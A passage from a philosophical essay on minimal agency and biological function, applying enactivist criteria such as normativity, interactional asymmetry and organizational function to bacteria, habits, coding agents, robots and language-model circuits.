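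This answer doesn't fit everything in the 2009 theory. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a note that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the agent's current state, acts as an external constraint on the agent. Read strictly, this means that receptor-guided swimming in *E. coli*, the best-studied bacterial behaviour, happens to the cell and is not something the cell does. Their table avoids the problem by specifying *metabolism-dependent* chemotaxis. But their formal definition requires only that the modulation help maintain some of the system's processes, which receptor-guided swimming usually does, and Barandiaran and Moreno require some decoupling from metabolism. The looser reading is more plausible because the cell builds its receptors and lives on what they help it find. The standard can therefore belong to the cell even when the cell does not monitor whether it is meeting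 it.

### From "needed for survival" to "ought"

The derivation of norms from survival has four steps:

1. A bacterium continues to exist only while its state stays inside its viability region.
2. In its present surroundings, certain activities keep it there.
3. So these activities are necessary for it to continue.
4. So the bacterium ought to perform them.

The first three claims are causal, and a biologist could test them, but the fourth is normative. A candle flame continues only while oxygen reaches it, yet nobody concludes that the flame ought to draw in more air. An enactive theorist can reply that a flame, unlike an organism, neither produces its own parts nor regulates its situation. That is true, but these are more facts about how the two systems work, and it isn't obvious why adding such facts should yield an "ought".

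One way to close the gap is to bring in a goal. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda says that a system with a goal is required, other things being equal, to do whatever is necessary to reach it in the circumstances. Step 4 then follows if the bacterium's goal is to continue existing. Fulda recognizes a goal when a system reaches the same end despite disturbances and changes its route when it has to. An amoeba hunting smaller organisms does this, but so does a guided missile. Fulda's distinction is that designers determine the missile's goal, while organisms determine their own. This brings back the question the derivation was meant to answer, which is how a physical system comes to have a goal of its own.

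Immanuel Kant thought that people cannot help judging living things as purposive, and that biologists need such judgements to guide their research. But he did not think the judgements explain how purposes could arise from matter. Moss (2024) asks whether recent theories of biological autonomy have got beyond this position. He also asks whether norms can begin only with the living cell, or whether a consistent naturalist has to look for their precursors in lifeless matter.

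Part of the difficulty is that "norm" can mean a reason to do something or a standard by which something succeeds or fails. The derivation provides a standard that nobody has to choose, but no reason why a bacterium should survive. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic wants the bacterium to die, but will still agree that its repairs are failing. Adaptivity strengthens the case because an adaptive system's distance from the limit also affects what it does next, unlike a flame's. The normativity condition requires only a standard that arises from the system, so the derivation is enough for minimal agency, although "ought" is too strong a word for the result.

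### Behaviour that does not serve survival

If all of an organism's norms came from its own survival, much of what organisms do would count as failure. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards. When a virus infects some strains of *E. coli*, the infected cells kill themselves before the virus has finished multiplying, which protects their neighbours. Neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, chase and engulf bacteria. Fulda notes that they do this to protect the host, whereas an amoeba does much the same for food.

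One reply open to Barandiaran and colleagues is that, under their definition, an adaptive action maintains "some of the processes" that constitute the system, so it need not prolong the whole life. This would cover the salmon's swimming, which keeps its breathing and balance going even as it exhausts the fish. But it makes the condition very easy to meet. A Parkinsonian tremor might meet it by helping to keep a muscle working, yet the table lists the tremor as satisfying no norm.

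They also allow one self-maintaining system to contain another. A neutrophil is part of an animal that maintains itself, so its action can be a success for the animal. This works less well for the infected *E. coli*, because it is doubtful that a population of separate cells is an individual in the required sense. They also allow norms that come from something other than metabolism, such as a network of habits. Such norms may explain why a person risks their life for a cause, but they don't help explain what bacteria do.

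Fulda lists reproduction and the completion of a life cycle alongside survival as things that organisms organize themselves to achieve. This is closer to the biology, but it means that the norm of reproducing no longer comes from the organism's precariousness. A history of natural selection would explain that norm more directly. Survival therefore seems to be only one source of biological norms, though it can still explain the norms that apply to a bacterium looking for food.

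### Whose norms does a language model follow?

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the normativity condition. Their first reason is that it isn't precarious. Its weights last whether or not anyone uses them. A bacterial spore can also lie dormant for years, so inactivity alone doesn't show that something has no norms. But once a spore germinates, the cell has to find food or die, whereas a model is at no more risk when it is answering a question than when it is stored on a disk.

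The second reason is that developers choose the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training. Barandiaran and Almendros call it "completely extrinsic" to the system's operations. An external origin is not decisive, however, because the 2009 paper accepts that an individual can take over norms from its society, provided that the individual succeeds or fails by them and that this has some effect on it. A language model's wrong answers change its weights only during training, and then to improve a score, not to keep the model in existence. A company may withdraw a model that answers badly, but the company, not the model, notices the failure and acts on it.

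A language model in use gets its goals from a prompt. People also carry out tasks that others give them, so this alone does not show that the model lacks goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a person's task belongs to a network of interests and plans through which the person maintains an identity. Their own example is that they struggle to write a line correctly because they want to make a good contribution as philosophers. They find no such network behind a model's answers. They call the answers "purpose-structured" because the training texts express human purposes, and "purpose-bound" because later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable.

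Finally, they observe that language models can often identify mistakes in their earlier output when asked, yet "never 'realize' their mistake unless prompted to do so". They take this as a sign that no norm is at work in the model while it produces the text.

This is out of date as a description of reasoning models. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers and a required output format. During training, the model began to stop partway through a solution, re-examine earlier steps and try another approach. DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of this, although its original training text very probably contained people correcting themselves. R1-Zero corrected itself within a single output, which makes it a stronger counterexample than a coding agent that repairs its code after a failed test, because the test report is new input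 and could count as a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros also mention that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models, which is hard to reconcile with "never".

They could reply that a model which writes "wait" and then checks its work has prompted itself. But by that standard, a person who notices a slip in their own speech would also have prompted themselves, and the argument would no longer separate models from people. They also cite a 2024 finding that language models are not much better at judging plans than at producing them. That is a reason to doubt that self-correction is reliable, but not to doubt that it occurs.

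Self-correction still doesn't make the norm the model's own, because a system can detect and correct departures from a standard that someone else set. An autopilot corrects its heading toward a destination it didn't choose. R1-Zero learned to check its steps because doing so raised a score that DeepSeek had defined. The *E. coli* cell that follows an inedible attractant, by contrast, fails by its own standard without detecting the failure. So even if models had never learned to correct themselves, that would have been weak evidence that they lack norms of their own. The case against their having such norms depends on the other fact that Barandiaran and Almendros point to, which is that a model continues to exist in the same way whether its answers are right or wrong.

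## Action-perception loops and who initiates them

A language model could be the source of what it does even if it has no norms of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues count a person's body as the active source of a Parkinsonian tremor, although the tremor satisfies no norm. Of their three conditions for agency, AI agents come closest to meeting this one, interactional asymmetry, because tools let them change something and then read the result.

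In an action-perception loop, a system's actions change what it senses next, and what it senses changes how it acts. Franklin and Graesser require such a loop of every agent. Barandiaran and colleagues consider this criterion too weak because the system and its environment affect each other. For example, wind pushes a sail and the sail deflects the wind, but this interaction alone doesn't determine which of them is acting.

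### Energy and statistical influence

Kauffman, and later Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, looked for the source of an action in its energy supply. On their view, an agent channels a flow of energy into work and uses the work to maintain its own processes. This correctly identifies the source in some cases. For example, pumping ions out through the membrane against the direction they would drift counts as the cell's own action because the cell supplies the energy, while bursting because water floods in does not.

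The gliding bird doesn't fit this view, because the wind supplies most of the energy. One could reply that the bird causes the flight through the small effort of tilting its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues find this reply plausible, but it relies on a different idea of cause, in which the tilt matters for its effect on the flight rather than for the energy it contributes.

Another approach is to measure influence. A researcher records the states of an animal and its surroundings over time and calculates how well changes in one predict later changes in the other. If changes inside the animal reliably come first, the animal counts as the source. Barandiaran and colleagues object that many such measures assume constant statistics and nearly linear relationships, which living systems often lack, and that some clear actions, such as the dive off a cliff, leave almost no statistical trace. Even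 if a measure could distinguish dives from falls in a large sample of nearly identical cases, it might not identify a single dive as an action.

This second objection shows that a statistical measure can miss an action, but not that the diver failed to cause the dive. If the diver had kept still, they would have stayed on the cliff, whereas someone who falls would have gone over the edge anyway. *Discovering Agents* relies on comparisons like this between what a system does and what it would have done otherwise. Barandiaran and colleagues consider causation only in its energetic and statistical senses before replacing it with the weaker notion of modulation, which may be closer to ordinary causation than they suggest.

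### Changing the terms of the interaction

A system modulates its interaction with the environment when it changes some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is a subset of Q

S is the agent's state and E is the environment's state. The functions F and G give the rates at which these states change, dS/dt and dE/dt, and both rates depend on both S and E. Q is the set of conditions and constraints on the interaction, including constraints inside the agent and the environment. The conditions that the agent can alter make up p. The function H determines Δp, a change in p, from the agent's state during a limited time interval, T.

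The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side's change depends on both sides. Only the third sets the agent apart, because it has no counterpart in which E changes p.

Before the dive, the diver is standing on rock. A sequence of muscle movements changes S, which produces Δp, the loss of contact with the ground. The first two equations still hold, but under new conditions, so the body falls. In the middle of a field, the same movements would produce a short hop, because the result of an action also depends on the rest of Q. For the gliding bird, p would include the angle of its wings. A small change in that angle alters how the wind moves the bird, regardless of what supplies the energy.

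The condition is fairly lenient. An agent has to modulate the interaction systematically and repeatedly, but not constantly. In the extreme case, it may only be able to stop the interaction. The environment may also change p by accident, as when a gust bends a wing.

A thermostat seems to satisfy the equations. Its metal strip bends as the room cools, closing a circuit that turns on the heater, so the state of the strip changes how the room and the thermostat affect each other. A machine can therefore satisfy the equations without being much like an organism, although the 2009 definition as a whole excludes thermostats on other grounds.

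It is also unclear what belongs in p. If the angle of the wings counts as part of the bird's state, S, the third equation merges into the first and the asymmetry disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be rewritten as ordinary variables. They still admit that the modeller often has a choice, and suggest that one might instead compare the complexity of the mechanism behind the behaviour with the complexity of the interaction. Their table doesn't settle the matter either. In it, they pass the tremor and the bacterium because each system is the "energetic and dynamic source" of its movements, although they have just rejected energy and dynamic influence as general criteria.

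### What movement contributes to perception

The equations don't explain how a system comes to perceive its environment. In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that perceiving depends on mastering how sensations change with one's own movements. They called these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. The softness of a sponge, for example, lies in how the pressure on the fingers changes as they squeeze, rather than in a particular signal from the skin. According to *Perception as self-organizing interaction* (2026), this explains why perception stays stable when the light or the viewpoint changes. The sensory input varies, but an organism that has learned how the input depends on movement can allow for the variation.

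Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, found that the term covered several different things and gave each a definition:

- The sensorimotor environment is how sensation would vary with every possible movement, regardless of which movements the agent makes. For the sponge, it includes the pressure that any possible grip would produce.
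- The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths that movement and sensation take once the agent's movements also respond to what it senses. A person who loosens their grip when the sponge gives way will never feel some of the pressures that were possible.
- Sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern that does a job, such as a light double squeeze that tells a sponge from a stone.
- A sensorimotor strategy organizes such patterns according to a norm, for instance when someone chooses a quick squeeze over a careful one because they are in a hurry.

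Only the first of these is independent of how the agent is organized. A device could map it completely by moving at random and recording the results, even if it had no use for them.

The best-known experiment on movement and perception is Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 study of kittens. They reared the kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements turned the carousel. The other sat in a carrier mechanically linked to the first kitten, so it moved in the same way and received equivalent visual stimulation without walking. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, while the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated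 movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. Each kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other. This counts against the idea that passive kittens were too inhibited to react during the tests. The difference could still arise because the kittens paid less attention while being carried.

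Richard Walk and colleagues tested that explanation in 1988. They gave some passively moved kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a small cart by raising their heads to close a switch. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to distinguish depth even though they couldn't walk. Several laboratories also had difficulty replicating Held's related findings in people, and a few reported adaptation without any movement. The evidence therefore supports the view that moving oneself helps perception develop, and perhaps that it is sometimes necessary, but doesn't show that it always is.

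Held's experiments with people are more informative about what counts as being active. In one series, participants looked through prisms that shifted everything to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. In 1964, Held and Herschel Mikaelian let participants steer the wheelchair themselves, and they still didn't adapt. Starting and controlling their own motion was apparently not enough. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the kind of movement being corrected.

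### Habits as individuals above metabolism

Practising a movement can also make it more likely to recur. Some enactive theorists think this can give rise to a second kind of individual, made up of behaviour rather than chemical reactions, and the 2009 definition allows for such an individual.

*Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020) describes how a habit "calls" for its own exercise. Someone who always cycles to work along the river tends to do so even when another route is just as short. The tendency fades if they stop, so a habit is precarious, like a cell's membrane. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022), which describes a habit-based robot controller, goes further and compares habit's role in behaviour to the self-producing cell's role in biology.

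The proposal is about networks of habits that support each other, since a single habit is hardly an individual. For example, cycling to work makes it easier to get up early, and getting up early leaves time to cycle. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a person maintains an identity through this kind of network, with norms that go beyond survival.

Habits can even work against survival. Smoking keeps itself going while it damages the lungs, so the habit and the body persist under different conditions. This supports the claim that there are two levels. But it also makes the norms look odd, since a day without cigarettes is a failure by the habit's standard, and many smokers would call it a success. A defender can reply that the individual is the whole network, including the smoker's efforts to stay healthy. The theory then has to explain which habits belong to the network and what decides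 between them when they conflict.

Computer models have made the proposal more precise. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, treat a habit as a pattern of behaviour that maintains itself in the presence of other habits. They object to the usual view of a habit as a response that a stimulus makes more probable. In their model, a simulated robot's controller records the robot's sensor and motor values and how they were changing. When the robot comes near those values again, the record pushes the motors towards the same change. Records fade unless the robot returns to them, so a pattern of movement that keeps returning to the same values maintains itself.

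Later work applied the 2009 conditions to this kind of controller and concluded that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them stay viable. The result shows that asymmetry and norms can be studied together without modelling a metabolism. It is weaker evidence about natural habits, because the programmers decided that records would fade and that revisiting would renew them.

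Language models have a rough counterpart to habits. Once a phrase has occurred several times in a text, a model often becomes more likely to repeat it, and each repetition can strengthen the effect. Barandiaran and Almendros mention repetitive output as a sign that ChatGPT doesn't recognize its own failures. Such a loop reinforces itself, as a habit does, but it exists only in the text of one conversation and isn't part of a network of other habits.

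### A coding agent in the equations

Suppose that a program reads the date 03/04 as 4 March, although its users mean 3 April. A user asks a coding agent to fix this. Because such an agent works in steps, one can replace the rates of change in the first two equations with the next state, where n is the number of the step:

- Sₙ₊₁ = F_Q(Sₙ, Eₙ)
- Eₙ₊₁ = G_Q(Sₙ, Eₙ)

S is the context, the text the language model receives at each step. E is the repository (the program's files) and the computer that runs the program.

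1. The model outputs a request to read the file that handles dates. The scaffold carries it out and adds the file's contents to the context. S has changed and E has not.
2. The model outputs an edit that reverses the order of day and month, and the scaffold writes it to the file. This changes E.
3. The model requests a test. The test fails, and the scaffold adds a short error message to the context, so S changes again.
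4. The message doesn't say which date caused the failure. The model requests a change to the test tool's settings, so that every later test prints the values it used. This changes p.
5. The model requests the test again and receives a longer message, which shows that a second function still expects the month first.

The first three steps already form an action-perception loop, because the edit affects the test result and the result affects the next edit. But they are ordinary interaction under fixed conditions. Only the fourth step changes how the repository affects the context from then on, as the diver's jump changes how gravity affects the body.

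| Part of the model | In the example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| S | The context | The user writes the request, the model writes tool calls, and the scaffold adds results and may shorten the text |
| E | The repository and the computer | Earlier developers wrote the code, and the agent's edits change it |
| F | How the context changes in a step | The model's weights and the scaffold's rules for assembling text |
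| G | How the repository changes in a step | The operating system and the programs that the scaffold runs |
| p | Test settings, working directory | The model's tool calls, where the scaffold permits them |
| The rest of Q | Network access, available tools, time limits | The user and the developers of the scaffold |

The model and the scaffold satisfy the third equation only together, so the asymmetry belongs to the pair. The model picks the new setting, but its output is only text until the scaffold acts on it, and nothing in this example's scaffold would have picked that setting. If the user withdraws permission to change settings, those settings are no longer in p. The agent can then still repair the code but has fewer ways to modulate the interaction.

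The problem of the modeller's choice also applies to this example. Test settings are usually stored in a file in the repository, so one could count step 4 as another change to E, of the same kind as the edit in step 2. The diver's loss of contact with the ground is an obvious physical change, whereas in software both changes consist of writing to a file and differ in what the file is for.

### How much of the asymmetry condition an AI agent meets

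Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a language model can partly meet this condition. They describe ChatGPT as fundamentally reactive because it has no internal state and only responds to prompts. Its processing "rolls down" a fixed, though probabilistic, path to the next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, and they say that a model with extensions such as memory and tools can partly escape this passivity by "rewriting the landscape" through which it rolls. In the example, the model wrote the request that made the later error message more informative, and that message then shaped what the model did.

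Their reasons for conceding only part of the point are less convincing. One is that the model has no norms of its own to guide the interaction. But in the 2009 table, the tremor meets the asymmetry condition and fails only on normativity. If missing norms also counted against asymmetry, the tremor should fail both conditions. The 2009 paper does suggest that a better account of asymmetry would have to connect it with norms, so the two conditions may not be fully separable, but in that case the table needs correcting too.

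The other reason is that something outside the model has to start the loop. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) restates the 2024 verdict and adds that, at the time of writing, these interactions don't take place without human engagement and prompting. It also mentions newer products, including OpenClaw and Claude Cowork, that carry out instructions such as "manage my calendar". The user starts the task but doesn't prompt each step. The agents in OpenLife, an experiment with self-maintaining software, even schedule their own runs.

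A system shouldn't be disqualified because something outside it started the interaction. If a friend asks you to mend a bicycle, mending it is still your action. The third equation covers only the interval T, not what happened before it. The model can also end the interaction by producing a final reply instead of a tool call, which is the minimum that Barandiaran and colleagues require in extreme cases. Between the request and the reply, the model and scaffold together appear to meet the condition in the equations. The concession could therefore have been larger, although the thermostat example shows that meeting the condition establishes little.

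### Do tools close the loop?

According to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an organism constantly predicts its sensations and tries to reduce its prediction errors. It can do this by revising a prediction or by acting to make it come true. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can change the expectation or put on a jumper.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply this theory to language models. They conclude that the models fit it well, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. In basic training, a model can only revise its predictions, because people have already written the text it is predicting. They expected that the loop might soon close, and that the model might then become more aware of itself and might acquire a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the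 world.

Coding agents have since closed the action-perception loop within a task. An agent can see the result of an edit within seconds, though the result changes only its context, not its weights. Developers can add a slower loop that does change the weights by training the model on tasks in which it uses tools. OpenAI trained codex-1, its 2025 model for Codex, by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks in which the model could run the tests repeatedly.

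This doesn't yet give the model the drive to reduce prediction error that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A system with only that drive would have no reason to fix a test that failed predictably. Reinforcement learning instead rewards outcomes such as a passing test. A model may need to predict the results of its edits, but only as a means of earning the reward.

Opponents argue that language models lack needs and grounding in action, which they consider more basic than quick feedback. The philosopher Anthony Chemero argued in 2023 that language models differ from human minds because people are embodied, social animals with needs and concerns. In 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston (who developed active inference) and colleagues contrasted organisms with what they called passive AI. In their account, an organism learns a model of the world by controlling the interactions that keep it alive,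 so it constantly tests the model by intervening. A system that learns from recorded data, they say, does not ground its model in its own actions in this way.

"Passive" is a fair description of a model that only predicts recorded text. It fits less well when an agent edits a file to test its guess about a fault, because the edit is an intervention whose result can prove the guess wrong. The remaining objection is that the agent's continued existence doesn't depend on the result. This is the normativity condition again, and adding tools or speeding up feedback doesn't affect it.

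### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Placing a model in an action-perception loop creates a problem if the model learned from people's behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a system that acts by predicting the next action can have "delusions", treating its own actions as evidence about its task.

Suppose that a fault is equally likely to be in file A or file B. The training text comes from programmers who usually knew where the fault was and opened the right file nine times out of ten. An agent without this knowledge imitates them and happens to open A. If it reasons from the training text, the probability that the fault is in A, given that someone opened A, is

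(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

But the agent opened A by chance, so the probability is still 0.5 until it reads the file. It has become confident merely by acting. In the training text, a hidden factor, the programmer's knowledge, linked the choice of file to the location of the fault, but that link is missing when the agent chooses.

The remedy is to treat an action as an intervention once the system has produced it. The system may then learn from the effects of opening A, such as the code it finds there, but not from the fact that it opened A. To do this, it needs to know what causes what. *Shaking the foundations* describes how to train for this with two kinds of teaching signal. A teacher indicates what the right action would have been in the situation the learner reached, while for observations the learner receives what actually happened.

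No delusion arises if the records contain everything that influenced the programmers' choices, and *Shaking the foundations* notes that many domains may not be significantly affected. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts should also reduce the problem, because in those attempts the model chose the file without already knowing where the fault was.

Animals face a related task, since they have to distinguish sensory changes they cause from changes in the world. When you turn your eyes, the image on the retina moves, but the room seems to stay still. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt explained this by proposing that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict the resulting sensation. A scaffold does something superficially similar when it labels tool calls and results in the model's context, but the model still has to learn to treat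 the two differently.

### Robots and the need for a body

Vision-language-action models extend the loop to physical movement. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output commands for a robot's motors. The robot moves, the camera records a new view, and the model produces the next command. The third equation applies more clearly here than in software, because a robot that turns its camera changes which parts of the room can affect it. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such systems bring AI much closer to embodied theories of mind, which have traditionally been sceptical of AI, but they think it is too early to judge the systems' success.

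Many of these robots learn from recordings in which a person operates the robot by remote control. They are a little like the passive kitten, because someone else initiated the movements that produced the images. But the recordings also include the motor commands, and the kitten had no access to its partner's commands. A model can therefore learn how views depend on movements before it has moved anything itself. If Held was right about people in wheelchairs, this kind of learning would be a poor substitute for self-initiated movement in an animal, but not necessarily in a machine that learns by a different mechanism.

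In the master's thesis *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) argues that agency requires a sense of embodiment because an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits. Miller accepts that some AI models are already low-level agents and allows for agency in a small world, such as a simple game. One of Miller's examples is Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle sideways to hit a ball. A program that had learned the game struggled when researchers moved the paddle higher up the screen, whereas people adapted quickly. Miller suggests that little had changed for the people, who were still using the same hands and eyes, but that for the program it was like having to control one's hand from a metre away.

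This is evidence that an agent benefits from having a stable set of senses and movements across many tasks. It is less clear that they have to be physical. A coding agent reads files and runs commands in much the same way in every repository, so its tools could provide some of the same stability. The 2009 paper leaves open whether tools belong to the agent, to its environment or somewhere in between, and whether features of the environment that repeatedly depend on an agent should count as part of that agent.

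## Where functions come from: past selection or present organization

A coding agent can change files and react to the results without having any standard of its own by which it succeeds or fails. Survival is such a standard for a bacterium looking for food, but it doesn't explain why a salmon should spawn and die. Many philosophers of biology instead base the standard on the functions of an organism's parts, since a part that has a function can fail to perform it. A river has no function, so it doesn't malfunction when it dries up, but a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned even if no doctor ever examines it.

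Listing what a part does is not enough to identify its function. A heart pumps blood, but it also makes a thumping noise. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes two accounts that have dominated the debate since the 1980s. One, the causal role account, defines a function as any causal role that a part plays within a complex system. People who study the insides of neural networks often mean no more than this by a component's "function". But a diseased heart also plays a causal role, for instance in a heart attack. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that such accounts cannot adequately separate functional contributions from dysfunctional or irrelevant effects. They want a theory of function to explain why the part exists and to determine what it is supposed to do.

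### Functions from history

Larry Wright's definition from the 1970s says that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. But the definition also fits things that have no function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats an old counterexample in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. By Wright's definition, the leak's function is to poison people.

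Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this result by requiring that functions come from natural selection. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and the offspring inherited such hearts. The function of a heart today is the effect for which selection favoured earlier hearts. Those hearts thumped too, but thumping didn't help their owners reproduce. This is the etiological theory, from the Greek word for "cause". On this theory, a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped, so it counts as malfunctioning.

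The etiological theory makes function depend entirely on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate's heart pumps blood as Davidson's does, but the duplicate has no ancestors, so the theory implies that his heart has no function. If it stopped, he would die, but no part of him would have malfunctioned. Defenders can reply that biologists need to explain real hearts, all of which have a history. Butlin similarly accepts that such a duplicate would not immediately be an agent.

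This reply protects the theory as an account of actual organisms, but the duplicate also reveals a weakness that doesn't depend on imaginary cases. Mossio and colleagues object that an etiological function gives no information about the present system. Under the theory, a trait that once helped its bearers keeps its function even if it now does nothing.

AI companies routinely copy a model's weights, and each copy inherits the original's history because the numbers in the original caused the numbers in the copy. If a random number generator happened to produce the same file, the model would run identically, but its parts would have no etiological functions.

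### From offspring to synapses

Natural selection takes generations, but a brain acquires useful structures within one life. No one's ancestors evolved connections for reading, yet it seems right that some connections in a reader's brain are for recognizing letters. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, therefore drops the requirement that a trait's bearer reproduce. On this theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or retention within a population. A young brain grows more synapses than it keeps. If some survive because they helped to recognize letters, recognizing letters is their function. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, discuss treating operant conditioning (reward making a behaviour more frequent) as selection too.

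The phrase "within a population" excludes cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but hardness isn't what a rock is for. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) understands a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Synapses may do this by competing for space and chemical support, whereas a hard rock usually lasts just as long whether or not the soft one beside it crumbles.

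Millikan also accounts for new traits through derived functions. A chameleon may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because it derives that function from the mechanism that matches skin to surroundings, which selection favoured. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports that Garson counts the products of neural selection and conditioning among the new traits that Millikan's theory cannot cover. If derived functions can cover these traits, the etiological theory does not need competition among synapses to explain their functions.

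### Functions from present organization

Mossio and colleagues keep Wright's idea that a part exists because of what it does, but locate the circle in the living body. In their organizational theory, a part has a function in a system if three conditions hold:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization, through the constraints it exerts, produces and maintains the part.
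3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it makes distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body builds and nourishes it, and the body makes many other organs that do other jobs. Oxygen meets the first and third conditions, but the body doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. A candle flame, which the 2009 paper counts as closed, fails the third condition because everything in it helps maintain a single pattern. A heart that has stopped pumping is dysfunctional because it fails the first condition but still meets the other two. The standard for dysfunction comes from what bodies of that kind need.

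Davidson's duplicate is much less of a problem for the view that functions come from present organization. Its heart keeps the body alive and the body immediately starts maintaining the heart, so the heart has a function almost from the start.

The theory may be too liberal, however. Garson objects that closure fits hurricanes, and his objection applies here if a storm can be divided into parts that do different work. The theory also assigns functions generously within organisms. Mossio and colleagues hold that how often a contribution occurs is irrelevant to whether it is a function. Suppose that a scar happens to press on a weak artery and stops it from bursting. Because the body made the scar and maintains it, holding the artery would seem to be a function of the scar, whereas an etiological theorist would call it a lucky accident. Mossio and colleagues also allow the heart's noise a secondary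 function if doctors use it to diagnose and treat patients, since this helps maintain the heart. The heart's primary function is still pumping, because even the simplest way a human body can stay alive requires it.

Reproduction causes the opposite difficulty, since a womb or a testicle does little to keep its owner alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no reproductive function within the individual. They suggest that the organs belong to a larger self-maintaining system of successive generations, but admit that they have not yet worked out a theory of such systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) returns to the problem. Treating successive generations as one system is plausible for a lineage of animals, but it brings back some of the history that the organizational theory was meant to avoid. The etiological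 theory has no trouble with reproductive organs, because reproduction is central to natural selection.

### A circuit that copies

Trained language models often contain a circuit that copies from earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" occurs again several pages later. One part of the model has marked each earlier word with the word before it. A second part, which researchers call an induction head, searches for a word marked "Mrs", finds "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next word. This circuit forms during training by gradient descent, and developers don't write it into the program. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

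A simplified calculation shows why the circuit stays. The model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Let *s* be the amount that the circuit adds to the score of the word it copies, let *p* be the probability that the model gives this word, and let η be the size of a training step. For the usual measure of error, *s* changes as follows:

- If the copied word is the one that comes next, *s* rises by η(1 − *p*).
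- If another word comes next, *s* falls by η*p*.

If the copied word is right a fraction *q* of the time, the average change is

*q*η(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)η*p* = η(*q* − *p*).

With *q* = 0.6, *p* = 0.2 and η = 0.1, *s* grows by 0.04 a step on average. It stops growing when the probability the model assigns to the copied word is about equal to how often that word occurs. So the circuit is there because copying predicted the text, which fits Wright's pattern.

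### Is gradient descent selection?

In natural selection, many variants exist and some leave more offspring. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, without running any alternatives.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless classes gradient descent as cumulative selection, with the network as the entity and its parameters as the features that change. The paper considers the objection that selection works on random variation, whereas the gradient biases variation, and compares gradient descent with selective breeding. This answers the objection, since breeders also steer variation. But a breeder still chooses among several actual animals, so the comparison doesn't resolve the problem that gradient descent has no rivals to select among.

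*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation inside the network. Training starts from random weights, which contain many faint patterns, and strengthens those that reduce the error. The formula for the copying circuit suggests that these patterns affect each other. If another circuit already makes "Okafor" likely, *p* is high, and training strengthens the copying circuit less, or may even shrink it. This looks like the interaction that Garson requires of a population. But circuits are much harder to count than synapses because one weight can belong to several circuits, so it is unclear which individuals make up the population.

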